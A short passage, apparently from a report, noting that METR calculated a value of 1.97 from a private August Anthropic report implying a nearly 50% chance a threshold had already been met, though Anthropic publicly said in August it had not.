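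The same rule would have triggered a warning earlier. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from the private August report, which, assuming similar uncertainty, implies a nearly 50% chance that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic said publicly in August that it had not, and its investors first read in November that it might soon do so.
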